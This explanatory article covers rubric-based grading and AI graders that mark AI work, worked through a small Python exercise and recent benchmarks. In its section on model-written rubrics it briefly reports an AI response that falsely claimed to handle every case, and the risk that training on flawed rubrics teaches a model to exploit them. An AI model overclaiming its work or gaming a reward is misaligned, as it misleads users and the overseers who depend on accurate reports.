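# Rubric-based grading against a model solution, and what it teaches about checking AI graders of AI work

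## Rubrics, model solutions and AI systems that grade AI

Rubric-based grading means marking work against a written list of requirements, often alongside a worked correct answer. Teachers and examination boards have long marked this way, and since the 1960s researchers have built machines to do part of the job. Large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, now mark both student work and the output of other AI systems, from medical advice to computer code. Developers use those marks to compare and train AI systems, so grading mistakes affect both the comparisons and the training. Researchers in educational testing have long asked how far to trust machine graders, but the question is fairly new in AI.

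### The standard and its parts

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work, usually with points for each. Each criterion is a requirement that the work meets, partly meets or does not meet. A model solution, sometimes called an official or reference answer, is a worked correct answer that the grader compares the work with. The rubric and model solution together make up the standard. An AI grader, often called an "LLM judge" in the research literature, is a language model that applies a standard to a piece of work.

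A small programming exercise has all of these parts. The task is to write a function that takes a list of numbers and returns the second-largest distinct number, or the value None if there is no such number. For the list 7, 2, 9 the right result is 7. For 5, 5, 3 it is 3, because the repeated 5 counts once. The model solution reads:

```python
# Drop repeated values, sort the rest, return the last but one.
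def second_largest(numbers):
    distinct = sorted(set(numbers))
    if len(distinct) < 2:
        return None
    return distinct[-2]
```

The rubric has three criteria, worth one point each: the answer handles repeated values, it handles lists with fewer than two distinct values, and it explains the method. Now suppose that someone, or some AI system, hands in this:

```python
# Sort the list and return the second-last item.
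def second_largest(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

The answer works for 7, 2, 9 and for any other list of two or more different numbers. For 5, 5, 3, it sorts the list into 3, 5, 5 and returns 5 instead of 3. For 4, 4, it returns 4 instead of None, and it crashes on a list with a single number. Its comment explains what the code does. The correct marks are therefore "not met", "not met" and "met", or one point out of three.

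Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, require a rubric to state its criteria in words, organise them, divide them into independent units, and let a grader verify each unit separately with a repeatable result. The example meets these requirements reasonably well, although graders could disagree about how much explanation "explains the method" requires. Many educationists would call a list of yes-or-no requirements a checklist, and reserve "rubric" for something that also describes what weak, middling and strong work looks like on each criterion. By that usage, many of the "rubrics" in AI research are checklists.

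A grader can also give one overall mark instead of scoring each criterion separately. Education research calls the first approach holistic grading and the second analytic. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe holistic judgements as faster to make but less informative. Adding up the scores for each criterion and reporting only the total also loses information. A correct function with no explanation earns two points out of three, and so does a well-explained function that handles repeats but crashes on a one-number list, even though their writers need different advice.

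Totals also depend on weights. Aich and colleagues give each criterion in a rubric a weight, using negative weights to penalise something undesirable. A criterion's share of the scoring is the absolute value of its weight divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The faulty function earns a third of the points with equal weights but only a fifth with weights of 5, 3 and 2, even though the grader's three judgements are the same.

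### Three educational traditions

Automatic grading of programs goes back to 1960, when Hollingsworth described a grader in use at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Its first batch of twenty student programs took five minutes on an IBM 650. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 121 papers from 2017 to 2021 and found that most tools still mainly grade correctness. They usually run unit tests, which feed the program an input and compare the result with the expected one, though some tools compare the code itself with a reference solution. Few grade readability, ease of maintenance or documentation. The usual tools would therefore cover the two criteria about behaviour in the example, and a person would grade the explanation.

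Tests can also miss things a teacher would notice, because they check only outputs. *Discovering Multiple Design Approaches in Programming Assignment Submissions* (KN, Chakrabarti and Gupta, 2021) gives the example of an exercise that requires Quicksort, a sorting procedure. A program that sorts in some other way produces identical output and passes. Someone also has to think of the tests. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2026) describes listing test cases by hand as tedious and prone to inaccuracy. Its method generates the grader from the assignment author's own model solution.

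Essays have no expected output to grade against. Ellis Page and colleagues at the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade in December 1964, and their solution to this problem shaped the field. Page distinguished the qualities a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice, from the features a computer could measure in their place, such as the proportion of uncommon words. He called the first "trins", for intrinsic, and the second "proxes", for approximations. Page's *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) reported a trial on 272 school essays, each marked by at least four teachers. The program measured thirty proxes, including commas, prepositions and average word length, and a regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' marks. The weighted proxes correlated with those marks at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect.

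Page then fitted the weights on half the essays and had the program mark the other half. A table headed "Which One is the Computer?" gave the correlations among the program and four teachers. They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and the program's did not stand out. This was a real achievement, but the trial established only that the program could predict marks. By Page's own account, it largely ignored word order. The teachers also agreed only moderately with each other, so matching them was a modest target.

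Later work had the same aim. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), a training course for testing specialists, defines automated scoring as scoring open-ended test items "by mimicking human scoring". The programs, called automated scoring engines, learn from answers that humans have already marked. *Retrospective. Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing* (Aull, 2024) discusses what these systems don't measure. It cites researchers at the Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation, who acknowledged in 2013 that such systems do not directly judge whether an essay's reasoning is sound, how good its evidence is or whether its facts are right.

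Short-answer grading lies between the other two traditions. The student writes anything from a phrase to a paragraph, and the grader looks for content and mostly disregards style, relying mainly on a reference answer. One research group split the reference answer "A long string produces a low pitch" into four claims: there is a long string, the string produces something, a pitch is produced, and the pitch is low. The grader could then look for each claim separately. The Educational Testing Service's c-rater likewise had test authors enter each required idea as its own sentence. A list of such ideas is close to what AI researchers call a rubric, and short-answer grading resembles what AI graders now do more than the other two traditions do.

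### How AI graders came to mark AI output

Language models removed the need to collect marked answers before building an automated grader. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) describes how earlier developers trained a specialised model on scored responses, whereas a teacher can now give a general-purpose model the task and the relevant context in ordinary language. This makes grading much easier to set up. However, developers of the older engines had to collect human marks for training and could hold some back for testing. A general-purpose model can grade without any human marks, so collecting them to check its grading becomes an extra step.

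AI developers also wanted such graders, because simple programs can check a sum or run code against tests but cannot judge whether a reply to a worried patient is good. Chen and colleagues trace how grading methods for such replies developed. Around 2023, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) such as MT-Bench had a strong language model judge another model's answer as a whole. These judgements gave little insight into why an answer succeeded or failed, so researchers moved towards explicit criteria. For HealthBench, a medical benchmark of 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. By then developers were also using rubric marks as a training reward, a score that training pushes the model to raise.

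Universities have adopted the same arrangement for grading students. Sölch and Krusche (2026), in *Scaling Assessment of Student Models with LLMs*, describe a system at the Technical University of Munich that grades software design diagrams. It gives a language model the problem statement, the student's diagram in text form, the instructor's grading instructions and any example solution. The language model drafts feedback, and a human grader accepts, changes or discards each item before the assessment becomes final.

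### The work, the grade and the check on the grade

The Munich system has three layers, and much confusion about machine grading comes from failing to distinguish them. The first layer is the work, here a student's diagram. The second is the grade, meaning the marks and any written feedback. The third is the check on the grade, which may be a human reviewer or a study that compares the grader's marks with trusted marks. Trusted marks are marks that people treat as correct when checking a grader, and they usually come from trained humans who have settled their disagreements. When AI grades AI, language models may produce the work, grade it and check the grade.

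Mistakes can occur in the work, in the grade, or in the trusted human mark used to check the grade. The second-last-item function mishandles repeated values, which is a mistake in the work, so a grader should withhold the point for that criterion. A grader that awards the point has made a mistake in the grade. But if the human who supplied the trusted mark never tried 5, 5, 3 and recorded the criterion as met, the study will count the grader that withheld the point as wrong and the one that awarded it as right.

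The standard can also be wrong. If the model solution returned 5 for the input 5, 5, 3, a grader could follow it faithfully and mark down every correct answer. Aich and colleagues complain that much research on rubrics fails to distinguish the standard from the grader. Researchers judge a rubric by how well AI graders agree when they use it, or by how much a model improves when trained on it. Neither test detects when a clear, consistent rubric measures the wrong thing.

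### Four kinds of grading error

A grader gives marks and often written feedback, and each can be wrong in two directions. The examples in this table are all about the second-last-item function.

| Error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | The grader credits a criterion that the work does not meet | The grader tries only 7, 2, 9 and awards the point for repeated values |
| False fail | The grader denies a criterion that the work does meet | The grader overlooks the comment line and withholds the point for explaining the method |
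| False alarm | Written feedback reports a fault that is not in the work | The feedback reports a failure on negative numbers, which the function sorts correctly |
| Missed fault | Written feedback leaves out a fault that is in the work | The feedback covers repeated values and omits the crash on a one-number list |

Errors in individual marks can cancel out in the total. A grader that makes both the false pass and the false fail in the table still awards one point out of three, the correct total, even though two of its three judgements are wrong. A correct mark can also come with wrong feedback. For example, a grader may rightly deny the point for repeated values but give negative numbers as the reason. Anyone who tries to repair the function from that feedback will look in the wrong place.

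False passes are fairly common in ordinary teaching. *Automating Autograding* (2024) compared instructors' tests for introductory programming exercises with tests that a language model wrote. The instructors' tests let through 14.6% of the invalid student programs, and the language model's tests let through 0.2%. People reviewed only the programs on which the two sets of tests disagreed, so an invalid program that passed both sets counted as valid. The true rates are therefore probably somewhat higher.

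The study calls this figure the "false positive rate". A "positive" here is a valid program, so a false positive is a bad program that gets credit. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) uses the same convention for conditions that language models write to check a program's output. One such condition accepts 20 as the largest of 5, 2 and 10, so the buggy program that produced the 20 passes, which is a false positive. Another rejects −2 as the largest of −5, −2 and −10, which is a false negative.

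In the literature on finding defects, the "positive" is the defect. KN and colleagues therefore use "false negative" for a real defect that the checking method misses. A "false positive" in this literature is a reported defect that does not exist. A wrongly accepted function is thus a false negative under this convention, but a false positive if "positive" means that the grader accepted the work. A published false positive rate of 15% may describe a lenient grader or a harsh one, depending on which convention it follows.

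## Writing the rubric and the model solution

Two careful markers can disagree about a piece of work because the criterion leaves them a choice. The second criterion for the programming exercise is that the answer handles lists with fewer than two distinct values. Suppose a student hands in this function:

```python
# Return None for short lists, otherwise sort and take the second-last item.
def second_largest(numbers):
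    if len(numbers) < 2:
        return None
    return sorted(numbers)[-2]
```

It correctly returns None for an empty list and for a list with a single number. For 4, 4 it returns 4, when the right result is None. One marker awards the point because most such lists work, and another withholds it because one kind does not. The criterion covers three situations without stating whether all three must work. Three narrower criteria settle the matter:

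| Criterion | Verdict on this function |
|---|---|
| Returns None for an empty list | Met |
| Returns None for a list with one number, such as 7 | Met |
| Returns None for a list that only repeats one number, such as 4, 4 | Not met |

A marker can now decide each one by running the function once.

### Rules for a criterion

Several research groups have published rules for writing criteria, and the rules largely agree. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics automatically, requires a criterion to test one requirement, to have an explicit condition for passing, and to make sense without other criteria or outside material. The last rule matters because the AI grader sees only the response and one criterion, without the task. That grader could apply "returns 3 for the list 5, 5, 3" but not "returns the right value for the second example". *PReMISE* (Roy,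 Pujari and colleagues, 2026) adds that a criterion's scoring conditions must not contradict each other and that the criterion must make clear when it applies.

A marker must also be able to check the criterion from the work. "The student understands why repeated values matter" is a poor criterion because the marker has to guess what the student was thinking. In 2025, Xiaoming Zhai and colleagues at the University of Georgia saw Mixtral, an older language model, make such guesses when marking middle-school science answers. If a student mentioned a rise in temperature, Mixtral inferred that the student knew particles move faster when heated. A human teacher would not have inferred that from the answer. A criterion such as "states that the particles move faster" leaves less room for this kind of inference.

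Criteria about facts need a fixed reference. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a shop accepts returned electronics for 30 days, but a fluent reply to a customer says 60. A grader whose rubric asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply may score it highly. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, calls a criterion "ungrounded" if it requires a factual check without supplying the facts, a source or a way of checking. The criterion "States that electronics can be returned within 30 days" is grounded, and a marker who has never seen the shop's policy can apply it.

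The exercise's third criterion, "explains the method", needs similar treatment. It could become "includes at least one sentence describing the steps the function takes". A one-line comment would meet that version. An instructor who wants students to explain why the steps work would need a different criterion.

Splitting criteria can skew the marks. If each of the three new criteria were worth one point, short lists would count three times as much as repeated values. Giving each a third of a point restores the old balance. The criterion about 4, 4 also overlaps with the one about repeated values, so a function that counts repeats as separate values loses marks twice for one mistake. The overlap is still worth keeping here because a function that removes repeats and then takes the second-last item passes on 5, 5, 3 but crashes on 4, 4.

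A rubric can have the wrong weights even when every criterion is sound. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the criteria that a panel judged less essential. A language model generated and played the panel's five expert profiles, so some of these cases may be reasonable disagreements. Wrong weights can still change marks a lot. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the second-last-item function from the previous section earned a fifth of the points, all for a single comment line. If the weights were reversed, the function would earn half the points for the same line.

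Aich and colleagues also tested whether a language model could spot faulty rubrics. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, introduced known faults, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each version or report that there was none. The model was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the unaltered rubrics as sound and missed the fault in all 60 rubrics with ungrounded criteria. A rubric that has passed an AI review may therefore still lack the facts a grader needs.

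### Rubrics for one question and rubrics for all

A department can save work by using one general rubric for all programming exercises, with headings such as correctness, edge cases and efficiency. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Nakka and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with writing a rubric for each question, using 80 student answers from a university Java exam and 150 submissions to 25 algorithm problems on a practice website. Pairs of final-year students agreed on the marks that the study treated as correct. For a Java question about reading cricket data from a file, the question-specific rubric gave one mark for each of nine steps, including opening the file, skipping the line of column names and closing the file afterwards.

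Several language models graded each answer and voted on the mark. On the algorithm problems, their marks correlated with the human marks at 0.825 with specific rubrics and 0.562 with a general one. On the Java exam, the correlations were nearly identical, at 0.900 and 0.904. Pathak and colleagues conclude that specific rubrics are clearly better, but only one of their two sets of answers supports this. They suggest that the general rubric worked about as well on the Java exam because the questions were straightforward and left little room for different approaches.

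The comparison also favoured the specific rubrics, because the human markers had used them too. A grader with the general rubric had to reproduce marks based on a standard it had not been given. The algorithm result therefore does not show that the specific rubrics produced fairer marks, though it is still useful to an instructor who wants an AI grader to follow a particular marking scheme.

Narrow criteria can make a grader harsh. When Pathak and colleagues gave a model one criterion at a time for the Java exam, its marks averaged about 11.5 points out of 35 below the human marks. When they gave OpenAI's model the whole rubric, its marks averaged about three points above the human marks. They explain that a model given a single criterion tends to give zero unless the code meets it completely. An instructor who wants to forgive small slips should therefore say so in the criterion.

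### Criteria or official answer: Lin's experiment

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the criteria and the official answer each contribute to grading. Lin had built a tool that turns published exams into tests for AI systems. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads the exam documents once and extracts each question with its official answer and any published criteria. Cheaper models then do all the grading, and Lin wanted to know whether they were good enough.

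The experiment used 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations. They covered eight subjects and called for short answers, essays or drawings, with the drawings described in words. The six AI graders were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort, meaning how much the model works through a problem before answering. The same six also answered every question. Lin added two answer sheets, one blank and one containing the official answers where the exam boards had published them. Each grader marked all eight sheets three times, which gave 3,456 verdicts on single questions.

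Lin measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between answers with the differences between graders:

reliability = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between graders + remaining variance)

For the six AI-written sheets the value was 0.922, where 1 means that it makes no difference who grades. More reasoning effort raised the marks GPT-5.6 Luna earned as a writer from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but hardly changed the marks either model gave as a grader. Swapping the two most expensive graders for the two cheapest changed the average answer's mark by only 0.019. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, gave much the same marks as the cheap ones.

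Lin then removed parts of the standard for 12 of the questions and had the same graders mark the same answers again, once under each condition. This added 1,152 verdicts.

| What the grader had | Reliability | Rise in average mark, as a share of full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 | – |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | 0.074 |

Removing the criteria changed almost nothing. Removing the official answer as well made the graders more generous and less consistent. Reasoning effort also began to matter, as high-effort graders stayed closer to the original marks. Without either the criteria or the official answer, the graders still separated the six writers as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question, where they could work out the answer themselves. On questions that they could check only against the official answer,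 the spread between writers shrank to about a third. Lin concludes that nearly all of a rubric's effect on grading comes from the official answer.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of verdicts suggests. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no published official answer, so the "official answer only" condition presumably gave graders only the question. Graders also scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another, both with 26 scoring levels and with no guidance at all. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have been unable to tell good prose from mediocre prose. Lin acknowledges that only human markers could settle this. The case against criteria therefore rests on at most nine questions, most of which ask for specific content.

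No human marked any of the answers, so Lin relied on the two added sheets. The blank one always scored zero, and the one copied from the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks. But a grader that holds the official answer can easily recognise a copy of it, as could a program that compares text. Neither sheet tests the harder job of accepting a correct answer in different words and rejecting a wrong one that resembles the official answer. When graders didn't have the official answers, the copied sheet still averaged 0.957, while marks in general rose. This suggests that the official answer mainly helps graders withhold marks.

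The AI writers also scored well, averaging close to 90% of full marks. Criteria with several levels are most useful for deciding how much credit half-right answers deserve, and a class of struggling students would produce many more of those. So I take the experiment as good evidence for including an official answer wherever one exists, but weak evidence for dropping the criteria.

### Errors in the official answer

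Graders that rely on an official answer repeat its mistakes, and even experts' answers contain some. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. It asked for numerical answers, partly to avoid needing a language model to decide whether two formulas were equivalent.

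The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems with web access. It first appeared to have failed several others, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. Each time, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

Two other questions did not fully specify their conventions, so more than one answer was defensible. Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept each convention the AI systems had used. The programming exercise would have the same problem if the task did not mention None. One student might return None for 4, 4 and another might raise an error, and a key that allowed only None would fail a reasonable answer. It is better to fix the task before anyone attempts it, but a marker who finds the gap afterwards should widen the key for everyone.

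Older physics benchmarks had more serious problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from existing exercises and exams, the physicists blamed the AI system in 4 of 152 cases. The other 148 came from faulty questions, wrong reference solutions or grading mistakes. For example, one grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. All 152 cases came from questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every attempt, so they do not show how common faulty keys are in general.

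In CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 expert-written problems in condensed matter theory, physicists repaired the question or the reference solution for 29 problems and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method.

Re-examining only rejected answers misses some errors in the key. If an AI system and the key make the same mistake, the answer passes and nobody looks at it again. This is unlikely when the answer is an unusual number, but it can happen when both mistakes have a common source, and some of the physicists in *TheoPhysEval* had used AI tools on their own problems. A safer check is to have a second person solve the problem without seeing the key. The physicists in Ansari and colleagues' study did this for CritPt, another of the benchmarks, because its official solutions were not public.

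### Several valid methods

A model solution can also be correct but incomplete, because it shows one method where several would work. This function solves the programming exercise without sorting the list or removing repeats:

```python
# Keep the two largest distinct numbers seen so far.
def second_largest(numbers):
    first = second = None
    for n in numbers:
        if first is None or n > first:
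            first, second = n, first
        elif n != first and (second is None or n > second):
            second = n
    return second
```

This program gives the right result for every list in the earlier examples. A grader that looks for the steps of the model solution would mark it down because it never builds a list of distinct values. Under the criterion "returns 3 for the list 5, 5, 3", it earns full credit. Criteria about results are therefore usually safer than criteria about steps, unless the exercise is meant to teach a particular method. Tests of results can also be too narrow, and instructors' test suites sometimes reject correct programs.

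Pathak and colleagues dealt with this by listing several methods in the rubric. One of their algorithm problems asks whether two words are anagrams. A student can count the letters of the first word and subtract those of the second, count each word's letters separately and compare the counts, or sort both words' letters and compare the results. The rubric gives each method its own steps, worth four marks in total, and the AI grader first identifies which method the student used. Marking the steps allows partial credit for an unfinished attempt, which testing only the final result does not. But someone must think of the methods in advance, and the mark for a student who uses a fourth method still depends on the grader's judgement.

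### Rubrics that models write

Writing a good rubric for every question is slow, so developers increasingly have language models do it. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that these rubrics can be worse than none, citing two figures that need some context.

Human-written rubrics improve an AI grader's accuracy by an average of 27 percentage points compared with model-written ones. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had AI graders choose the better of two responses and counted how often they agreed with human preferences. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 57.8% with its own rubrics to 84.9% with human ones, and gains across the seven models tested ranged from about 22 to 28 points. The test used 1,147 pairs chosen to be difficult, and in many of them the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. The gap could well be smaller on ordinary pairs.

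The human rubrics were also written with unusual care. Two people each wrote a rubric of yes-or-no requirements without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria the two writers agreed on. The writers included requirements that the task implied but did not state, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

The models often missed requirements of this kind. The best of five generation methods recovered only 54% of the human criteria. One task asked for code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric required the response to say so and define what it would cover. The model-written rubric omitted this requirement and instead required particular software libraries that nobody had asked for. As a result, it favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle everything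 over one that was honest about its limits. Developers who train a model on such a rubric risk teaching it to exploit the omission.

The survey's second figure is a fall in GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics it had written itself. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, are the source. The fall occurred when GPT-4o wrote the rubric from the task alone. They tried other ways of writing rubrics too, with two older models and two sets of response pairs, JudgeBench and PPE:

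| Rubric | GPT-4o on JudgeBench | GPT-4o on PPE | Llama 3.1 405B on JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B on PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined in several rounds | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

In all four comparisons, graders did worse with rubrics written from the task alone than with no rubric. Using sample responses to write the rubrics recovered most or all of the loss, though graders still did slightly better with no rubric in three of the comparisons. Graders did best with the refined rubrics in all four. To make these, Shen and colleagues started with eight sample responses and had the model split any criterion that more than two of the responses met. They discarded criteria that favoured a weaker model's responses over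 a stronger model's, removed duplicates, and gave less weight to criteria that tended to produce the same verdict as each other.

This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' rule that people should write rubrics without seeing the responses. The rule stops writers from tailoring the criteria to a favourite answer, whereas a model can learn from the samples which differences matter in practice. A writer can get both benefits by drafting the rubric first and then trying it on real answers. Zhang and colleagues did a version of this, checking their finished rubrics against responses the writers had not seen.

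The gap between human and model-written rubrics has since narrowed. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that learns criteria from pairs of responses that are hard to tell apart. On *RubricBench*, the method cut the gap from 24.1 points to 0.3, although human rubrics remained better on safety questions, such as when a model should refuse a request. Chen and colleagues were therefore too pessimistic in stating that extra computing cannot close the gap, at least for methods that learn from comparisons.

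Tkachenko and colleagues add criteria that the first draft of a rubric missed. One model writes a response that meets every criterion in the draft, and a second model, which sees only the task and the response, lists what is still missing. These omissions become new criteria. Across five benchmarks, rubrics from the full method agreed with human standards 9% better than those from the best competing method. On four of the benchmarks the standard was an expert-written rubric, so a model-written rubric that improved on the expert's would have lost credit for the improvement.

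*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared the two kinds on questions that need long, researched answers. When human annotators compared rubrics head to head, those that people had written for an earlier benchmark won 28% of the time, those that a language model had written from its own knowledge won 40%, and the study's own rubrics won 70%.

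## Comparing a piece of work with the standard

The simplest way for a program to compare an answer with a model solution is to count the words they share. Two common measures, BLEU and ROUGE, do this for single words and short runs of words. BLEU mainly measures how much of the answer appears in the model solution, and ROUGE how much of the model solution appears in the answer. Both are quick and need no marked examples, but they ignore meaning. If the model solution is "A long string produces a low pitch", the wrong answer "A long string produces a high pitch" matches six of its seven words, while the correct answer "The longer the string, the deeper the note" matches only one.

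The programming exercise has the same problem. The faulty function, which returns the second-last item, uses six different words, names and numbers (leaving out comments and punctuation), and all six appear in the model solution. The correct function, which keeps track of the two largest numbers, uses 15, and only six of them appear there. The share of a function's words found in the model solution is therefore higher for the faulty function. The share of the model solution's words found in the function is the same for both, at 6 of 11. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds that such measures often miss how well a text develops its argument and whether its facts are consistent.

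Automated scoring engines learn from human marks instead. Page's program weighed features that Page had chosen, while later engines use neural networks that learn their own features. The later engines usually agree better with human markers, but it is hard to find out why they gave a particular mark. They also need a lot of marked work. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement for short answers at hundreds of marked examples per question.

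An engine can learn standards that nobody wrote down, such as how leniently teachers mark small mistakes. It can also learn accidental patterns in the training answers. If every good answer removed repeats with `set`, the engine might learn to reward that word and give the two-largest function a low mark.

### Tests and repairs

Running the program avoids both problems. With the lists used so far as tests, the second-last-item function fails and the two-largest function passes, even if the instructor never thought of its method. But tests cover only the inputs someone chose and don't check the comment. Memon and Mohamed (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI for CS1 Code Grading*, also object that tests give no partial credit. A nearly perfect function with a missing colon does not run, so it fails every test, just as an empty file would.

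In 2013 Rishabh Singh, Sumit Gulwani and Armando Solar-Lezama published a method that measures how far a program is from being right. The teacher supplies a reference program and a list of corrections for common mistakes. The computer searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the student's program behave like the reference. For the second-last-item function, one correction would replace `sorted(numbers)` with `sorted(set(numbers))`. The function then returns 3 for 5, 5, 3 but crashes on 4, 4, because only one distinct number is left. A second correction fixes the crash by making the function return None when there are fewer than two distinct numbers. The two corrections also show the student what went wrong. However, the search can find only repairs that the teacher's list allows, and like the tests it does not check the comment.

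Memon and Mohamed tried a similar idea with a language model. GPT-4 either applied a rubric directly to short Java programs or repaired each program and then deducted marks for the repairs. Another model had written the programs to imitate poor, moderate and good student work, and teaching assistants marked them for comparison.

| Average mark out of 10 | Poor | Moderate | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
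| Teaching assistants | 2.3 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4, rubric applied directly | 3.2 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4, repair first | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.0 |

Memon and Mohamed argue that repairing first gives marks closer to the assistants' on moderate and good programs, but these averages suggest the opposite. The marks may be generous because a small repair can hide a large gap in understanding. Adding one word makes the faulty function handle 5, 5, 3, but its author may never have thought about repeated values.

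### AI graders that judge each criterion

An AI grader can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar words, give credit for half-finished code and judge whether a comment explains the method, all without marked examples. But it has to predict what a program will do unless it can run code.

An AI grader may also stick too closely to the model solution. *SoK* (2026), a review of grading for legal answers, describes a German benchmark that tested an AI grader against human graders. The AI and human graders disagreed most about presentation and about results that the writer had reached by different reasoning from the model solution. The AI grader's marks still correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders, within the range of disagreement among the humans.

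*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI graders on much longer work. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 cases, each with a piece of AI output, one criterion and a human verdict on whether the output meets it. In 1,615 cases the output is a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words). The other 843 use the full record of a coding agent, an AI system that works on a software project by itself. These records average 49,400 tokens and include the agent's messages, its commands and the results. A criterion might require the agent to read a file before editing it.

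Two groups of people judged every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. They had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so graders would probably do somewhat worse with ordinary rubrics.

The coding agents met 698 of their 843 criteria, so a grader that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy:

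balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria marked met + share of unmet criteria marked unmet) ÷ 2

A grader that passes everything scores 50% on this measure. Each model's score is the average of separate scores for four types of criterion in each kind of work. The table shows 5 of the 18 models tested.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
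| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.3 | 70.8 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best graders come close to the human reference, which is the average score of the two human groups against the settled verdicts. On coding records, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group 86.2, so GPT-5.4 was near the human average but well behind the hired annotators. The comparison also favours the humans somewhat, because the settled verdicts were developed from their own. All of these models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

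Peng and colleagues read through the errors and found two main types. In one, partial satisfaction, the grader gives a false pass to work that meets only part of a criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to give a study's title, its F-test and its finding on industry diversification, but the grader passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion.

In requirement expansion, the grader adds a condition that is not in the criterion, which can produce a false fail. One report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion unmet because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard.

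Stricter instructions can reduce false passes, but they don't make every grader more accurate. On a fifth of the coding cases, Peng and colleagues told graders to pass a criterion only if the evidence was explicit and complete. The instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An instruction that corrects a lenient grader can make another one too harsh, so developers need to test it on the model they plan to use.

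### One criterion at a time or several together

A developer can send a grader one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. *RubricEval* (2026), a test on short chat replies, found that separate requests were more accurate. For a GPT model, balanced accuracy was 82.2% with separate requests and 70.4% with the whole rubric. For a Qwen model, it was 77.4% and 69.9%. Having the model reason before its verdict added 7 to 9 points with either method.

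Peng and colleagues found that the effect of combining criteria in one request depended heavily on the type of work. On research reports, combining two to four criteria changed balanced accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding records, combining five lowered it by about 20 points for Kimi K2.6 and about 35 for GLM-5.1. The coding figures are rough, because they come from about 170 cases, of which perhaps 30 had unmet criteria. But every model they tested did worse on coding records with four or five criteria in a request. The losses may be so large because the grader has to find separate evidence for each criterion in the same long record.

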